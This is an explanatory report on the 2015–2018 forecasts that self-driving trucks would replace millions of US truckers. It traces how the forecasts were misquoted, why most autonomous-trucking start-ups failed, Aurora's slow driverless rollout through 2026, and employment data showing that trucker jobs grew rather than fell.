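# The 2015–2018 forecasts that self-driving trucks would put truckers out of work, and what happened

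## What did the forecasts say, and by when?

Several companies were testing self-driving trucks on American highways by 2016. Between about 2015 and 2018, newspapers, banks, think tanks and government economists warned that these trucks threatened millions of driving jobs. Some forecasters gave a date, while others said only that the jobs were at risk under certain conditions, such as a rapid switch to self-driving trucks. Journalists who repeated the numbers often left out the condition or added their own date.

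### Who is in the cab

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts vehicle automation into levels from 0 to 5. At levels 0 to 2 a human drives, though the truck may help by holding its lane or keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. A level 3 system does the driving, but a human must be ready to take over when asked. A level 4 system needs no human within a defined domain, such as motorways in fine weather, and a level 5 system would need none anywhere. A truck that still needs a driver on board leaves drivers' jobs much as they were. *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017), a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank linked to the OECD, deals only with levels 4 and 5.

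Companies also test their most advanced systems with people aboard, so the role of each person in the cab matters. A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving truck and must take over when needed. An observer rides along but is not responsible for driving. A driverless truck drives itself on public roads with nobody in the cab responsible for driving.

Developers started with highways because they are simpler to drive. Crossing traffic passes over or under the road, and there are few pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. The Richmond Fed's *Robots for the Long Haul* (2017) quotes Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, who ran the start-up Starsky Robotics: "Highway driving is a lot simpler than driving around San Francisco." City work also involves much more than driving, such as loading, finding a route and dealing with customers. Many companies therefore settled on what became known as the transfer-hub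 model, in which driverless trucks cover the highway stretch between depots and human drivers do the local legs at each end.

Automation could also save the most money in long-haul trucking, which moves freight between distant cities, mostly on highways. Drivers' pay and benefits made up about 35% of the cost of running a truck in the United States, and the law limits how long a driver may work, so the truck stands idle while its driver sleeps. The International Transport Forum thought driverless operation might cut operating costs by about 30%. The bank Morgan Stanley had estimated in 2013 that the industry could operate with two-thirds fewer drivers. This would halve the wage bill even if the remaining drivers earned 50% more.

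### How many truckers there were

Forecasters started from very different counts of the people at risk. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a report by White House economists, used the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of heavy-truck drivers, which was 1,678,280 in May 2015. Newspapers reported this figure as "1.7 million truckers." It covers drivers of vehicles of 26,000 pounds or more, in all industries. The bureau counted another 826,510 drivers of light trucks and delivery vans, which brings the total to 2.5 million.

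Those figures come from a survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed, and many truckers own their trucks. The Census Bureau surveys households instead. *Stick Shift* (2017), a report from the Center for Global Policy Solutions, used the bureau's data for 2010 to 2014 and counted more than 3.1 million delivery and heavy-truck drivers, or 4.1 million drivers with bus and taxi drivers included. The U.S. Department of Commerce counted 3.8 million "motor vehicle operators" for 2015, or 15.5 million workers if every occupation that automated vehicles could affect to some degree is included. So a forecast of 1.7 million lost jobs is not necessarily milder than one of 4 million, because each can mean every job in the group the forecaster counted.

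### The beer delivery

The best-known evidence for the forecasts was a beer delivery by Otto, a San Francisco company whose founders included former Google engineers. The ride-hailing company Uber bought Otto in August 2016, eight months after its founding, for a reported $680 million. That October, an Otto truck carried about 52,000 cans of beer 120 miles down Interstate 25 in Colorado, from Fort Collins to Colorado Springs, while its driver sat in the back of the cab.

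A human drove the sections off the highway. The International Transport Forum noted that traffic was light, the weather was good and police supervised the run. It showed that the system could handle a chosen stretch of highway in these conditions, with a qualified driver a few steps from the wheel. This was still some way from a driverless truck, and much further from a freight business that relied on driverless trucks.

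Estimates of when driverless vehicles would arrive varied by well over a decade, and any date for job losses depended on which estimate the forecaster accepted. A researcher named Underwood surveyed 220 self-described experts at a conference in 2014, and their median guess was that level 4 vehicles would be operating on US freeways by 2020. Frisoni and colleagues, writing in 2016, did not expect independent driverless operation before about 2035. Bob Costello, chief economist of the American Trucking Associations, the trade body for trucking firms, told the Richmond Fed that he did not think the technology "gets rid of the driver anytime soon".

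### The forecasts and their headlines

In September 2016 the *Los Angeles Times* published a story that Transport Topics carried as *Robots Could Replace 1.7 Million American Truckers in the Next Decade*. The 1.7 million was a count of heavy-truck drivers, not a modelled estimate of job losses. The date came from analysts and industry executives, who told the reporter that trucks without human hands at the wheel could be *on US roads* within a decade. They were forecasting the arrival of the first such trucks, not the replacement of a whole occupation, as the headline implied. The story's main character, Scott Spindola, hauled containers out of the Port of Long Beach and had just spent 20 minutes manoeuvring among them. He was an odd choice, because Otto meant to leave that kind of local work to humans.

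In December 2016, White House economists picked out occupations that consist largely of driving and estimated the share of jobs in each that automated vehicles might threaten. They put the share at 30 to 40% for school-bus drivers, who also look after children, and 20 to 60% for light-truck and delivery drivers. For heavy-truck drivers it was 80 to 100%, or 1.34 to 1.68 million jobs. Including buses, taxis and ride-hailing, the total was 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs "threatened or substantially altered".

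This is an estimate of exposure, the number of jobs whose main tasks a technology could in principle do. The economists did not forecast displacement, the number of jobs actually lost because a technology took over the work. They warned that theirs was not a net figure, since it left out new jobs, and that the changes "may take years or decades to occur", but they gave no date. The White House added in its online summary that on the available evidence it was "not possible to make specific predictions", though it did expect drivers to face displacement or a restructuring of their jobs. The weights are the weakest part of the estimate. The economists based them on their reading of job descriptions, case studies and surveys of technology, and giving heavy trucks a weight near 1.0 means assuming that a trucker does little that matters besides drive.

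Trade journalists at Supply Chain Dive noted "the absence of a timeline" in the White House estimate. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, wrote that according to the White House, 2 to 3 million drivers "will be replaced" over the next 15 years. The estimate did not say the losses were certain or give a 15-year period. The White House report does mention a period of roughly a decade or two, but for a different estimate, by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, of the share of all US jobs at risk.

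In March 2017 the Center for Global Policy Solutions, a Washington think tank, estimated that more than four million jobs would be lost "with a rapid transition to autonomous vehicles". It counted everyone who drives for a living and assumed that the technology would arrive quickly and do most of their work. Its researchers quoted companies' most optimistic predictions, that fully autonomous vehicles would be in regular use within three to five years, but set no date themselves. They wanted to know who would suffer if the change came fast, and the main part of their study is the breakdown by race, sex and state. *Insurance Journal*'s headline, *4 Million Driving Jobs at Risk from Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), omitted the condition that the transition be rapid.

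*Commercial Carrier Journal*, a trucking magazine, went further. It reasoned that if four million jobs were lost, about 120,000 driving jobs would remain, fewer than 80,000 of them in trucking. The Center for Global Policy Solutions reproduced the passage on its own site. The 120,000 figure looks like a rounding error. The think tank had counted roughly 4.1 million drivers but written "four million", and the magazine apparently treated the difference as jobs that would remain.

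The think tank's remedies included a basic income, a regular payment to households whether or not anyone in them has work. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, built his campaign on the same idea and proposed to pay every American adult $1,000 a month. In his speeches and his 2018 book *The War on Normal People*, he regularly cited truck drivers as an example of workers about to lose work to automation.

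Goldman Sachs's economists made the most misquoted of the forecasts in May 2017. They expected driver job losses to peak at about 25,000 a month, or 300,000 a year. They placed that peak "about 25 years from now", or around 2042, in a sentence quoted in FreightWaves' *Beyond the headlines*. They expected most of the losses to come several decades out because new vehicles replace old ones slowly. The forecast covered about 4 million truck, bus and taxi drivers, 3.1 million of them in trucking.

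Little of this survived in the coverage:

- Ausick (2017), in *How Many Jobs Will Self-Driving Trucks Eliminate?*, told readers of the financial site 24/7 Wall St. that the switch would come "slowly over the next decade or so", and credited the timing to Goldman Sachs.
- The Drive's *Self-Driving Cars Could Steal 300,000 American Jobs a Year, Goldman Sachs Says* has the losses arriving when the vehicles "finally hit the market".
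- CBS News' *How Self-Driving Technology Could Cost Jobs* leads into the figure with "in the near future".
- The Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs* keeps the 25 years but has the losses *starting* then instead of peaking, and assigns them all to trucking. The table under that title is the White House one.

Even FreightWaves, which got the date right, described 1.7 million of the drivers as long-haul truckers. That figure covers all heavy-truck drivers, including local ones.

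The International Transport Forum published its report at the end of the same month, with money and advice from truck manufacturers, hauliers and transport unions. Its analysts wrote four scenarios for how fast driverless trucks might spread, which they described as "not probabilistic forecasts". In the baseline scenario, driverless trucks do not reach public roads within 20 years. In the conservative scenario, they appear slowly from 2030. In the regulated scenario, governments allow them on all long-distance routes from 2028 and in cities from 2030. In the disruptive scenario, they start on half of long-distance routes in 2021 and in cities in 2022.

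The arithmetic for each scenario is short:

drivers needed = truck-kilometres × drivers per kilometre × (1 − driverless share)

For the United States, the analysts used 8.1 drivers per million kilometres driven a year. Without driverless trucks, the United States and Europe together would need 6.4 million drivers in 2030. In the two fast scenarios, between 3.4 and 4.4 million of those jobs would become redundant. Fewer people than that would lose work, because the analysts expected only 5.6 million people to be available for the 6.4 million jobs and assumed that 65% to 80% of would-be recruits would stay away once driverless trucks appeared. Over 2 million drivers would still be directly displaced by 2030.

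The formula does not account for the price of freight. If driverless trucks make freight cheaper, customers will ship more of it, and some of the extra work will go to human drivers. For this reason, the analysts wrote that they had probably overestimated the fall in demand for drivers. The forum's press release, *Driverless Trucks*, omits that warning. It gives a 50–70% fall in demand for drivers by 2030 "according to one scenario", although the range covers two scenarios. FreightWaves reported only the 70% figure. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the technology could eliminate as many as 4.4 million jobs.

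At least one study of the period put the change later than the 2020s. Securing America's Future Energy, a group that campaigns on energy policy, modelled the effect of autonomous vehicles on the whole labour market and projected no job transition before the mid-2030s. It expected the effect to peak around 2050, when the vehicles would add between 0.06 and 0.13 percentage points to US unemployment. This timing was close to Goldman Sachs's, but the study received far less press coverage.

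### What Otto and Uber said about jobs

Lior Ron, who co-founded Otto, told the *Los Angeles Times* in 2016 that a truck "can now move 24/7" with the driver asleep in the back. Later, he said, trucks might cover the longest stretches with nobody aboard, while drivers took them in and out of the depots like tugboats. When a moderator at a March 2017 conference asked what this meant for truckers, Ron said AI would be a "co-pilot" to them for the foreseeable future, according to *In 10 Years, Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Trucking, Says Otto Exec* (Vanian, 2017). He expected their work to shift from long hours on freeways to city driving. He also predicted in the same appearance that driverless trucks would routinely cruise US freeways within a decade. These predictions are hard to reconcile unless the drivers who leave the highway find work driving at either end of the route, and Ron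 did not say how many would.

In early 2018, some months before it closed its truck programme, Uber used federal statistics to model how self-driving trucks would affect trucking jobs. Alexis Madrigal described the work in *The Atlantic*, in an article that Route Fifty republished as *Could Self-Driving Trucks Be Good for Truckers?*. The model assumed that 25%, 50% or 70% of the trucks then in use would drive themselves between transfer hubs by 2028. Alden Woodrow, who led the product, said these rates were deliberately aggressive and not predictions. Uber also varied how many hours a day the self-driving trucks worked. In the model, longer hours made highway freight cheaper, so customers bought more of it, and each extra load needed a human driver at both ends. In Uber's scenarios, the new local jobs outnumbered the lost highway jobs.

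Uber and the International Transport Forum made similar assumptions about the trucks but reached opposite results, because the forum kept the amount of freight on its projected path while Uber let it grow as the price fell. How strongly freight responds to price is an empirical question, and Uber had an interest in a high estimate because it hoped to sell the trucks. Michael Watson, a supply-chain consultant who spoke to the Richmond Fed, expected cheaper haulage to create local delivery jobs, though probably not enough to make up for the losses.

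The outside experts Madrigal interviewed mostly accepted the outline but worried about the quality of the jobs. Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who studies trucking, pointed out that local for-hire driving has traditionally paid less and seen some of the worst labour abuses, especially at ports. Doug Bloch of the Teamsters, the truckers' union, agreed that hubs would create work but doubted that there would be a net gain. Madrigal also mentioned a pessimistic forecast from the McKinsey Global Institute, which had raised the possibility that 1.5 million trucking jobs would be lost over ten years.

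### Due dates

The forecast in the *Los Angeles Times* headline was the only dated one whose deadline had passed by December 2026. It was wrong, since the United States had more heavy-truck drivers than in 2015. The International Transport Forum's 2030 date has not arrived, but its disruptive scenario is already behind schedule. That scenario had driverless trucks running on half of long-distance routes in 2021, and they are still few in late 2026. The regulated scenario begins in 2028.

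| Forecast | Jobs | Due date | Passed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Los Angeles Times*, September 2016 (in Transport Topics) | 1.7 million US truckers replaced | September 2026 | Yes |
| White House, December 2016 | 2.2 to 3.1 million US driving jobs threatened or substantially altered | None ("years or decades") | No date to pass |
| Center for Global Policy Solutions, March 2017 | More than 4 million US driving jobs, if the transition is rapid | None | No date to pass |
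| Goldman Sachs, May 2017 (in FreightWaves) | 25,000 US driving jobs a month at the peak | Peak in about 2042 | No |
| International Transport Forum, May 2017 | 3.4 to 4.4 million of 6.4 million US and European jobs, if deployment is fast | 2030 | No |
| McKinsey Global Institute (in Route Fifty) | Possibly 1.5 million trucking jobs | 2027 or 2028 | No |
| Uber, early 2018 (in Route Fifty) | A net gain in trucking jobs, if 25% to 70% of trucks drive themselves | 2028 | No |

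## Why did driverless trucks take so long, and how many run now?

Most of the American companies testing self-driving trucks in 2018 had shut down, sold their businesses or moved to other work by the end of 2023. The Pittsburgh company Aurora Innovation began hauling freight with driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after missing two earlier launch dates. It had 25 trucks operating in late July 2026 and was aiming for 200 by the end of the year.

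### The companies that stopped

Uber closed the former Otto programme in July 2018, less than two years after the beer delivery. It said it wanted its engineers to concentrate on self-driving cars. The car programme was also in trouble, because in March one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. A month before the crash, Uber had settled a lawsuit in which Waymo, Google's sister company, accused it of using trade secrets that an Otto founder had taken. Uber stopped developing its own self-driving cars in December 2020, when it sold that division to Aurora.

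Starsky Robotics planned to let software drive on the highway and have people in an office steer the truck remotely at the start and end of each trip. In June 2019 it ran a truck with nobody aboard for about nine miles on a Florida highway, but it closed less than a year later. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, had once told the Richmond Fed that highway driving was simple. In a March 2020 essay, *The End of Starsky Robotics*, he wrote that machine learning had disappointed him because each further rare situation was harder to handle than the one before. He also said that investors paid for visible features and took little interest in safety engineering, which had absorbed most of his team's effort. A funding round then fell through. He still believed in the design and blamed the timing. His account of the investors may be self-serving, but larger companies also had trouble with rare situations.

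More companies left in 2023, after interest rates had risen and investors had lost patience with firms that had no revenue:

- Locomation shut down. It had planned convoys in which a human drove the first truck and a second truck followed automatically while its driver rested.
- Embark had joined the stock market in 2021 at a value of about $5 billion. It laid off most of its staff in March 2023, and Applied Intuition, a maker of simulation software, bought it for about $71 million.
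- Waymo set trucking aside in July to concentrate on its robotaxis.
- TuSimple announced in December that it would wind down its American business. It had run a truck for 80 miles through Arizona with nobody aboard in 2021. The following year one of its trucks swerved into a highway barrier with a safety driver at the wheel, and the board dismissed the chief executive during an inquiry into the company's dealings with a Chinese-backed start-up.

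*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the industry of the early 2020s as "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects". Before they failed, Starsky and TuSimple had each run a truck with nobody in it on a public highway. This was much harder than what Otto had done, but neither company managed to build a business from it.

Kodiak, which another Otto founder started in 2018, survived by switching from interstate highways to private roads in the West Texas oilfields, where speeds are lower and there is little other traffic. Its trucks there haul frac sand, which oil companies pump into wells to hold cracks in the rock open. Paxton calls this a good business and puts the fleet at about 35 trucks in 2025. Because these trucks run on private roads, they are not driverless trucks in the sense used here, and they do not compete for the long-haul work that the forecasters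 had in mind. Kodiak has not given up on that work, and in October 2026 its founder was talking about prioritizing highway uses, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

### Seeing far enough to stop

Developers chose highways for their simplicity, but Paxton argues that simplicity was the wrong criterion. An automated system has to avoid catastrophic failures, however well it drives on average, and a heavy truck at highway speed can do far more damage than a car in town.

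A truck also needs a long distance to stop, and its sensors must see at least that far ahead:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A loaded truck at 65 miles an hour covers 29 metres a second. If its self-driving system takes one second to react, and the truck then slows by 3 metres a second every second on a dry road, it travels 29 metres before braking starts and another 141 metres before it stops, a total of 170 metres. If a wet road halves the rate at which the truck slows, the total rises to about 310 metres. A car at 30 miles an hour with good brakes stops in under 30 metres.

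The sensors must also detect an object early enough for the software to tell whether it is harmless, like a plastic bag, or dangerous, like a truck tyre lying in the lane. Aurora's first-generation lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, reached about 500 metres. On the wet road, that leaves 190 metres, or six and a half seconds, to identify the object before the truck must start to brake. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) gives the range of the next generation as 1,000 metres. A truck at highway speed takes more than 34 seconds to cover that distance, and about 24 of those seconds would be available to identify the object. These are best cases, because small or half-hidden objects come into view later.

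In slides for a California state commission, Aurora (2026) listed the rest of the equipment: radar, arrays of cameras, and medium- and short-range lidars. The long-range lidar also measures how fast an object is moving, which helps the software tell a stopped vehicle from a slow one.

### Weather, roadworks and breakdowns

A freight company needs a truck that runs on most days of the year. In conditions a driverless truck can't handle, it stands still or the freight needs a human driver. Aurora had to extend its system one condition at a time. It approved driverless trucks for night driving in July 2025, some months after its launch. For the route from Fort Worth to El Paso, which opened that October, it had to show that a truck caught in a dust storm would slow down and, if it could no longer see well enough, pull over or leave the highway. Driving in rain and high wind had to wait for a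 software release planned for January 2026. In May 2026, Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) still listed heavier rain and the full range of complicated roadworks as conditions to be added.

A driverless truck that breaks down has nobody to put out the warning devices that U.S. federal rules require. When a truck stops on the shoulder of a highway, the driver has ten minutes to set out three of them, usually reflective triangles, at fixed distances along the road. Aurora and Waymo proposed using flashing beacons on the cab instead. The federal regulator refused in late 2024, and Aurora sued. In October 2025 the U.S. Department of Transportation let Aurora use the beacons, and a federal exemption on warning devices followed in October 2026.

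A driverless truck needs backup brakes and steering so that it can reach the roadside safely if the main ones fail, since no human can take over. Developers therefore can't just add a computer to an ordinary truck, and they depend on manufacturers for suitable vehicles. In October 2025, Volvo was already installing Aurora's equipment on a pilot production line, but it still had to validate the truck's own control software before those vehicles could run driverless.

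### Proof of safety, and who pays for a crash

No federal agency tests a self-driving system before it goes on the road, so each developer has to convince itself, its partners and its insurers that its system is safe. Test mileage alone cannot do this. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

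Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026. If 200 trucks each drove 225,000 miles a year, the rate Aurora reports for its busiest vehicles, they would need about six years to reach RAND's figure. Developers therefore rely on a safety case, a structured argument that draws on simulation, track tests and miles with a safety driver. Aurora says its system has caused no collisions in driverless operation, a claim that leaves out collisions the company attributes to others. The record is encouraging about ordinary crashes, but 440,000 miles is far too few to estimate the rate of deadly ones.

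Liability is also unsettled. If a trucker causes a crash, the victims can sue the driver and the employer. If the truck has no driver, they might sue the software developer, the truck maker or the owner. Paxton points out that Tesla could spread its driving software quickly because a human in each car takes responsibility for an accident. A driverless truck has no such person, so a truck maker has good reason to be cautious about a system that another company built.

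### Years of spending without revenue

Companies have to pay for all this testing long before it brings in any revenue. Starsky raised about $20 million in total. Aurora spent $195 million on research and development in the first quarter of 2026 alone, nearly ten times as much. It took in $1 million of revenue that quarter, and carrying the freight that earned it cost $6 million. By the end of March, Aurora had lost $5.4 billion since its founding.

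Aurora survived because it could keep raising money, including $460 million from selling new shares in the third quarter of 2025. Most of its rivals could not, and those that ran out of money never found out whether their systems would have worked with a few more years of development. The closures are therefore only weak evidence that the technology was impossible, and better evidence that the companies and their investors had expected it too soon.

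### Aurora's launch

Aurora first aimed to start its trucking service in late 2023. By November 2022, it had told investors that the service would start at the end of 2024 (Aurora, 2022). Two years later, it delayed the start again, to April 2025. It planned to begin with one truck and reach tens by the end of 2025 (Quartr, *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*).

Aurora met the new date but not the numbers. Its first driverless truck carried freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, had built the vehicles. A couple of weeks after the launch, it asked Aurora to put an observer back in the front of the cab, citing prototype parts in the trucks. Aurora agreed, though its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the observer was not needed for safety but that the request was Paccar's prerogative.

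Trucks that carry a paid observer still count as driverless, but they save no wages. By October 2025 Aurora had five trucks running and hoped for ten by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025).

The distance covered grew faster than the fleet:

| Date | Driverless miles since launch | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early September 2025 | 50,000 | Aurora |
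| Early October 2025 | 100,000 | Aurora |
| January 2026 | 250,000 | Aurora |
| April 2026 | 370,000 | Aurora |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | Paxton |

The January figure comes from Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter*. Aurora added about 150,000 miles between October and January but only about 120,000 between January and April, when it was running what it called a "leaner active fleet". Aurora also publicizes a larger total of 5.3 million commercial miles, which includes trips with a safety driver.

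Customers are interested in the trucks because they can keep going when a human driver would have to rest. The busiest, which work for the haulier Werner, average more than 4,000 miles a week. The route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is over 1,000 miles, too far for one driver to cover in a single legal shift.

Aurora is also moving beyond the transfer-hub model. It expected most of its 2026 revenue to come from trips that start and end at customers' sites, and it was testing trucks in customers' yards, at weigh stations and at fuel stops. If driverless trucks go all the way to the customer, they will create fewer of the new local jobs that Uber predicted.

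In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of trucks, which run without observers. To get around Paccar's objection, it bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, and hired an engineering firm, Roush, to fit the self-driving equipment. Aurora expects the new equipment to cost half as much as the old and to last a million miles. Paccar's chief executive said that month that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its self-driving trucks.

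### The rules in 2026

American states decide whether driverless vehicles may use their roads, and most now allow driverless trucks. Texas has permitted driverless vehicles since 2017, eight years before Aurora launched there, so state law explains little of the delay on the route where driverless freight began.

It mattered more in California, which had kept heavy self-driving trucks off its roads. The state changed its rules in spring 2026, and Aurora (2026) announced in July that it had applied to begin testing there with safety drivers. In August, California issued its first permits to test the trucks, and the Teamsters filed a lawsuit. The union had earlier sought legislation requiring a trained human in every heavy self-driving truck. State lawmakers passed such bills twice, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Opening California would let Aurora run from coast to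 coast across the southern states, but its application is an early step.

The federal government wants one set of rules for the whole country. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in 2026 that work on it had begun.

### Trucks on the road and trucks on paper

Urmson gave the clearest count on 29 July 2026, in remarks that Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reported. Aurora had 25 trucks operating, of which "a handful" were the new model. Only the new trucks can run without an observer, so very few cabs were actually empty. The larger numbers in news stories about Aurora are plans of various kinds:

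| Trucks | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operating, late July 2026 | 25 | In service |
| New International trucks by the end of September 2026 | 20 to 25 | Target |
| Operating by the end of 2026 | 200 or more | Target |
| Roush's production | 1,000 a year | Rate expected from October 2026 |
| Volvo trucks with Aurora's system | Hundreds | Planned production for 2027 |
| Hirschbach Motor Lines | 500 | Memorandum of understanding, with deliveries from 2027 |

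Paxton describes the Hirschbach deal as a customer commitment to buy 500 vehicles, but it was still a plan in May, when Aurora called it a memorandum of understanding and expected to settle the final contract later in the year. Similarly, the production rate of 1,000 trucks a year is a measure of how many the factory can build, not how many it has built.

Other companies account for few of the driverless trucks on American highways. Volvo and its partners had launched a freight service in Texas by October 2026, but Volvo did not plan to run its trucks driverless until the first quarter of 2027. Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, noted that only some of the self-driving trucks in the state ran without a backup driver.

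Aurora published its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026. Revenue was $3 million, three times as much as a year earlier, and the loss was 12 cents a share, according to Wilder (2026), in *Analysts’ Recent Ratings Changes for Aurora Innovation (AUR)*. With about two billion shares, the total loss was roughly $240 million.

Revenue gives a rough check on the size of the fleet. Aurora had told investors that 200 trucks would bring in about $80 million a year, or $100,000 per truck each quarter. At that rate, about 30 trucks would earn $3 million in quarterly revenue, though some of that money came from loads with a safety driver. The company's forecast of $8 million for the last quarter of 2026 implies an average of about 80 trucks. To meet that forecast and still reach 200 trucks, Aurora would have to add most of them in the final weeks of the year.

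## What happened to truck drivers' jobs, and how many were ever exposed?

The United States had 23% more heavy-truck drivers in May 2025 than in May 2015. Employment at firms that haul freight for others grew until 2022, then fell back to about its 2015 level by late 2026. Driverless trucks caused almost none of that decline, because they have done the work of only a few drivers. Even if the trucks had worked as promised, the detailed estimates suggest they would have put roughly 300,000 to 500,000 jobs at risk, compared with 1.7 million in the headlines.

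### Two counts of trucking jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes two counts that are easy to confuse. The one the White House economists used covers heavy-truck drivers in all industries. The other covers everyone employed in a single industry, truck transportation, which consists of firms that carry other companies' freight. It includes those firms' mechanics, loaders and office staff, but leaves out people who drive for other kinds of businesses, such as grocery wholesalers or concrete plants. Both counts omit self-employed truckers, who hold about 7% of heavy-truck driving jobs, according to the bureau's *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*.

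| | 2015 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers, all industries | 1,678,280 (May) | 2,062,040 (May 2025) |
| Heavy-truck drivers in truck transportation | 848,640 (May) | 900,880 (2025) |
| All staff in truck transportation | 1,455,500 (November) | 1,471,300 (October 2026) |

The driver totals come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2015* and its successor, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The latest industry figures come from the bureau's *Truck Transportation*. The 2015 industry figure comes from Overdrive's *Employment report* at the time and doesn't include any later revisions.

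The two counts diverge mainly because about 86% of the growth in heavy-truck drivers came from employers outside truck transportation. The largest of these employers are wholesalers, manufacturers and construction firms. The exact size of the rise is uncertain because the bureau changed its occupational classification and estimation method between 2015 and 2025. The count was already growing under the old definition, and reached 1,704,520 in May 2016.

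The number of heavy-truck drivers fell 0.4% between May 2024 and May 2025, from 2,070,480. The bureau estimates each year's mix of occupations from three years of employers' answers, so this count may be slow to show a downturn.

The truck transportation industry employed a record 1,588,600 people in October 2022, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *August 2026 U.S. Transportation Sector Unemployment* (2026). Employment had fallen to 1,462,600 by January 2026, then recovered slightly. In October it was 7.4% below the record.

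Older articles overstate truck transportation employment in 2025 because the first estimates were too high. In February 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its figure for December 2025 by 46,400 jobs, according to FreightWaves' *Annual employment report revision shows huge decline in truck transportation jobs*.

### Pay and productivity

The median heavy-truck driver earned $19.36 an hour in May 2015 and $28.19 in May 2025. Consumer prices rose by about 35% over the decade, so the 2015 wage was worth about $26.17 in 2025 money. Real pay therefore rose by about 8%. In 2025 the median driver earned 15% more than the median American worker. Since employers employed more drivers and paid them more, their demand for drivers must have grown.

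If machines were taking over the driving, trucking firms would move more freight for each hour their staff worked. Instead, output per hour in truck transportation fell by 1.3% in 2021, 2.7% in 2022 and 0.5% in 2023. It rose by 3.9% in 2024 but remained slightly below its 2020 level. Aurora did not start driverless deliveries until spring 2025, so they cannot explain the 2024 increase.

### Why the industry lost jobs after 2022

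Trucking firms hired heavily during the pandemic, when households were buying more goods, but demand for freight then fell. The industry's output fell by 1.2% in 2022 and 4.4% in 2023. In December 2024, Heavy Duty Trucking still described the freight market as "chronically sluggish".

Some trucking firms failed. The largest, Yellow, had about 30,000 workers and closed in the summer of 2023. In FreightWaves' *Monthly trucking employment report*, Uber Freight economist Mazen Danaf described its bankruptcy as the exception in a steady year for trucking jobs.

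In 2025 the federal government also began to reduce the supply of drivers. From June, roadside inspectors had to order drivers off the road if they did not meet the federal English standard. In September the U.S. Department of Transportation moved to stop states from issuing commercial licences to many non-citizens. It is hard to say how many job losses these measures caused, but freight prices suggest that drivers and trucks had become scarce. David Spencer of Arrive Logistics, a freight broker, told FreightWaves in February 2026 that the cost per mile of hauling a load had risen roughly 25% since late November. Prices in truck transportation rose another 10% between July and October 2026. *Fall Truck Driver Survey highlights growing competition for drivers* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that employers were competing harder for drivers by November.

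This is the opposite of what automation would do. A large fleet of driverless trucks would add capacity and push freight prices down.

The timing of the job losses does not fit automation as the cause either. Truck transportation was already down to 1,493,100 jobs in January 2025, so about four-fifths of the fall from the record high came before Aurora's first driverless delivery. In 2026, as Aurora's fleet grew, the industry added a few thousand jobs.

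### How many drivers the trucks could have replaced

A short sum gives the scale of any displacement:

drivers replaced = driverless trucks × (weekly miles per truck ÷ weekly miles per human driver)

If Aurora reaches its target of 200 trucks by the end of 2026, and each covers twice a human driver's weekly miles, the fleet would do the work of about 400 drivers, or 0.02% of the occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 237,600 openings for heavy-truck drivers a year, or about 650 a day, many of them to replace people who retire or change occupation.

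The assumption about mileage is reasonable for a busy truck. Federal rules limit a driver to 60 hours of work in seven days. A driver who spent all 60 hours driving at an average of 60 miles an hour would cover 3,600 miles, but few come close because loading, waiting and inspections use up working time. Long-haul drivers commonly cover 100,000 miles a year, or about 2,000 a week, while Aurora's busiest trucks average more than 4,000 miles a week.

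Even a truck that covers 4,000 miles a week could do more, because at 60 miles an hour it is moving for only about 67 of the week's 168 hours. In *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2023), a modelling study based on freight from the logistics company Ryder, the savings levelled off at about 100 driverless trucks for a network with 6,842 loads, because the simulated trucks could work around the clock. A truck that never stopped would cover about 10,000 miles a week, as much as five drivers. Two hundred such trucks would replace 1,000 drivers, or 0.05% of the occupation.

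The effect so far is much smaller. Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles up to June 2026 amount to less than four and a half years' work for one long-haul driver. They were spread over more than a year, so the fleet did the work of about four drivers. For most of that time, Aurora also had observers riding in the cabs.

### How many jobs were exposed

Driverless trucks did not arrive in the thousands on schedule, so employment data don't measure the effect they would have had on drivers' jobs. To estimate that effect, researchers had to identify which drivers do work that such trucks could take over.

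Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, thought that journalists had greatly exaggerated the number. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, gave three reasons:

- Forecasters misread the official statistics and so counted too many truckers. The category of heavy-truck drivers sounds like long-haul trucking, but in 2015 it included 55,970 people who drove for cement and concrete manufacturers and 65,150 who drove for grocery wholesalers.
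- Truckers do more than drive. They also inspect their trailers, secure the cargo and often help to unload it, and somebody will still have to do this work.
- Long-haul trucking is much easier to automate than local work, and it accounts for a minority of the jobs.

One estimate is that at most about 400,000 jobs were exposed. The figure is rough because it had to be based on a 2002 government survey of how owners used their trucks.

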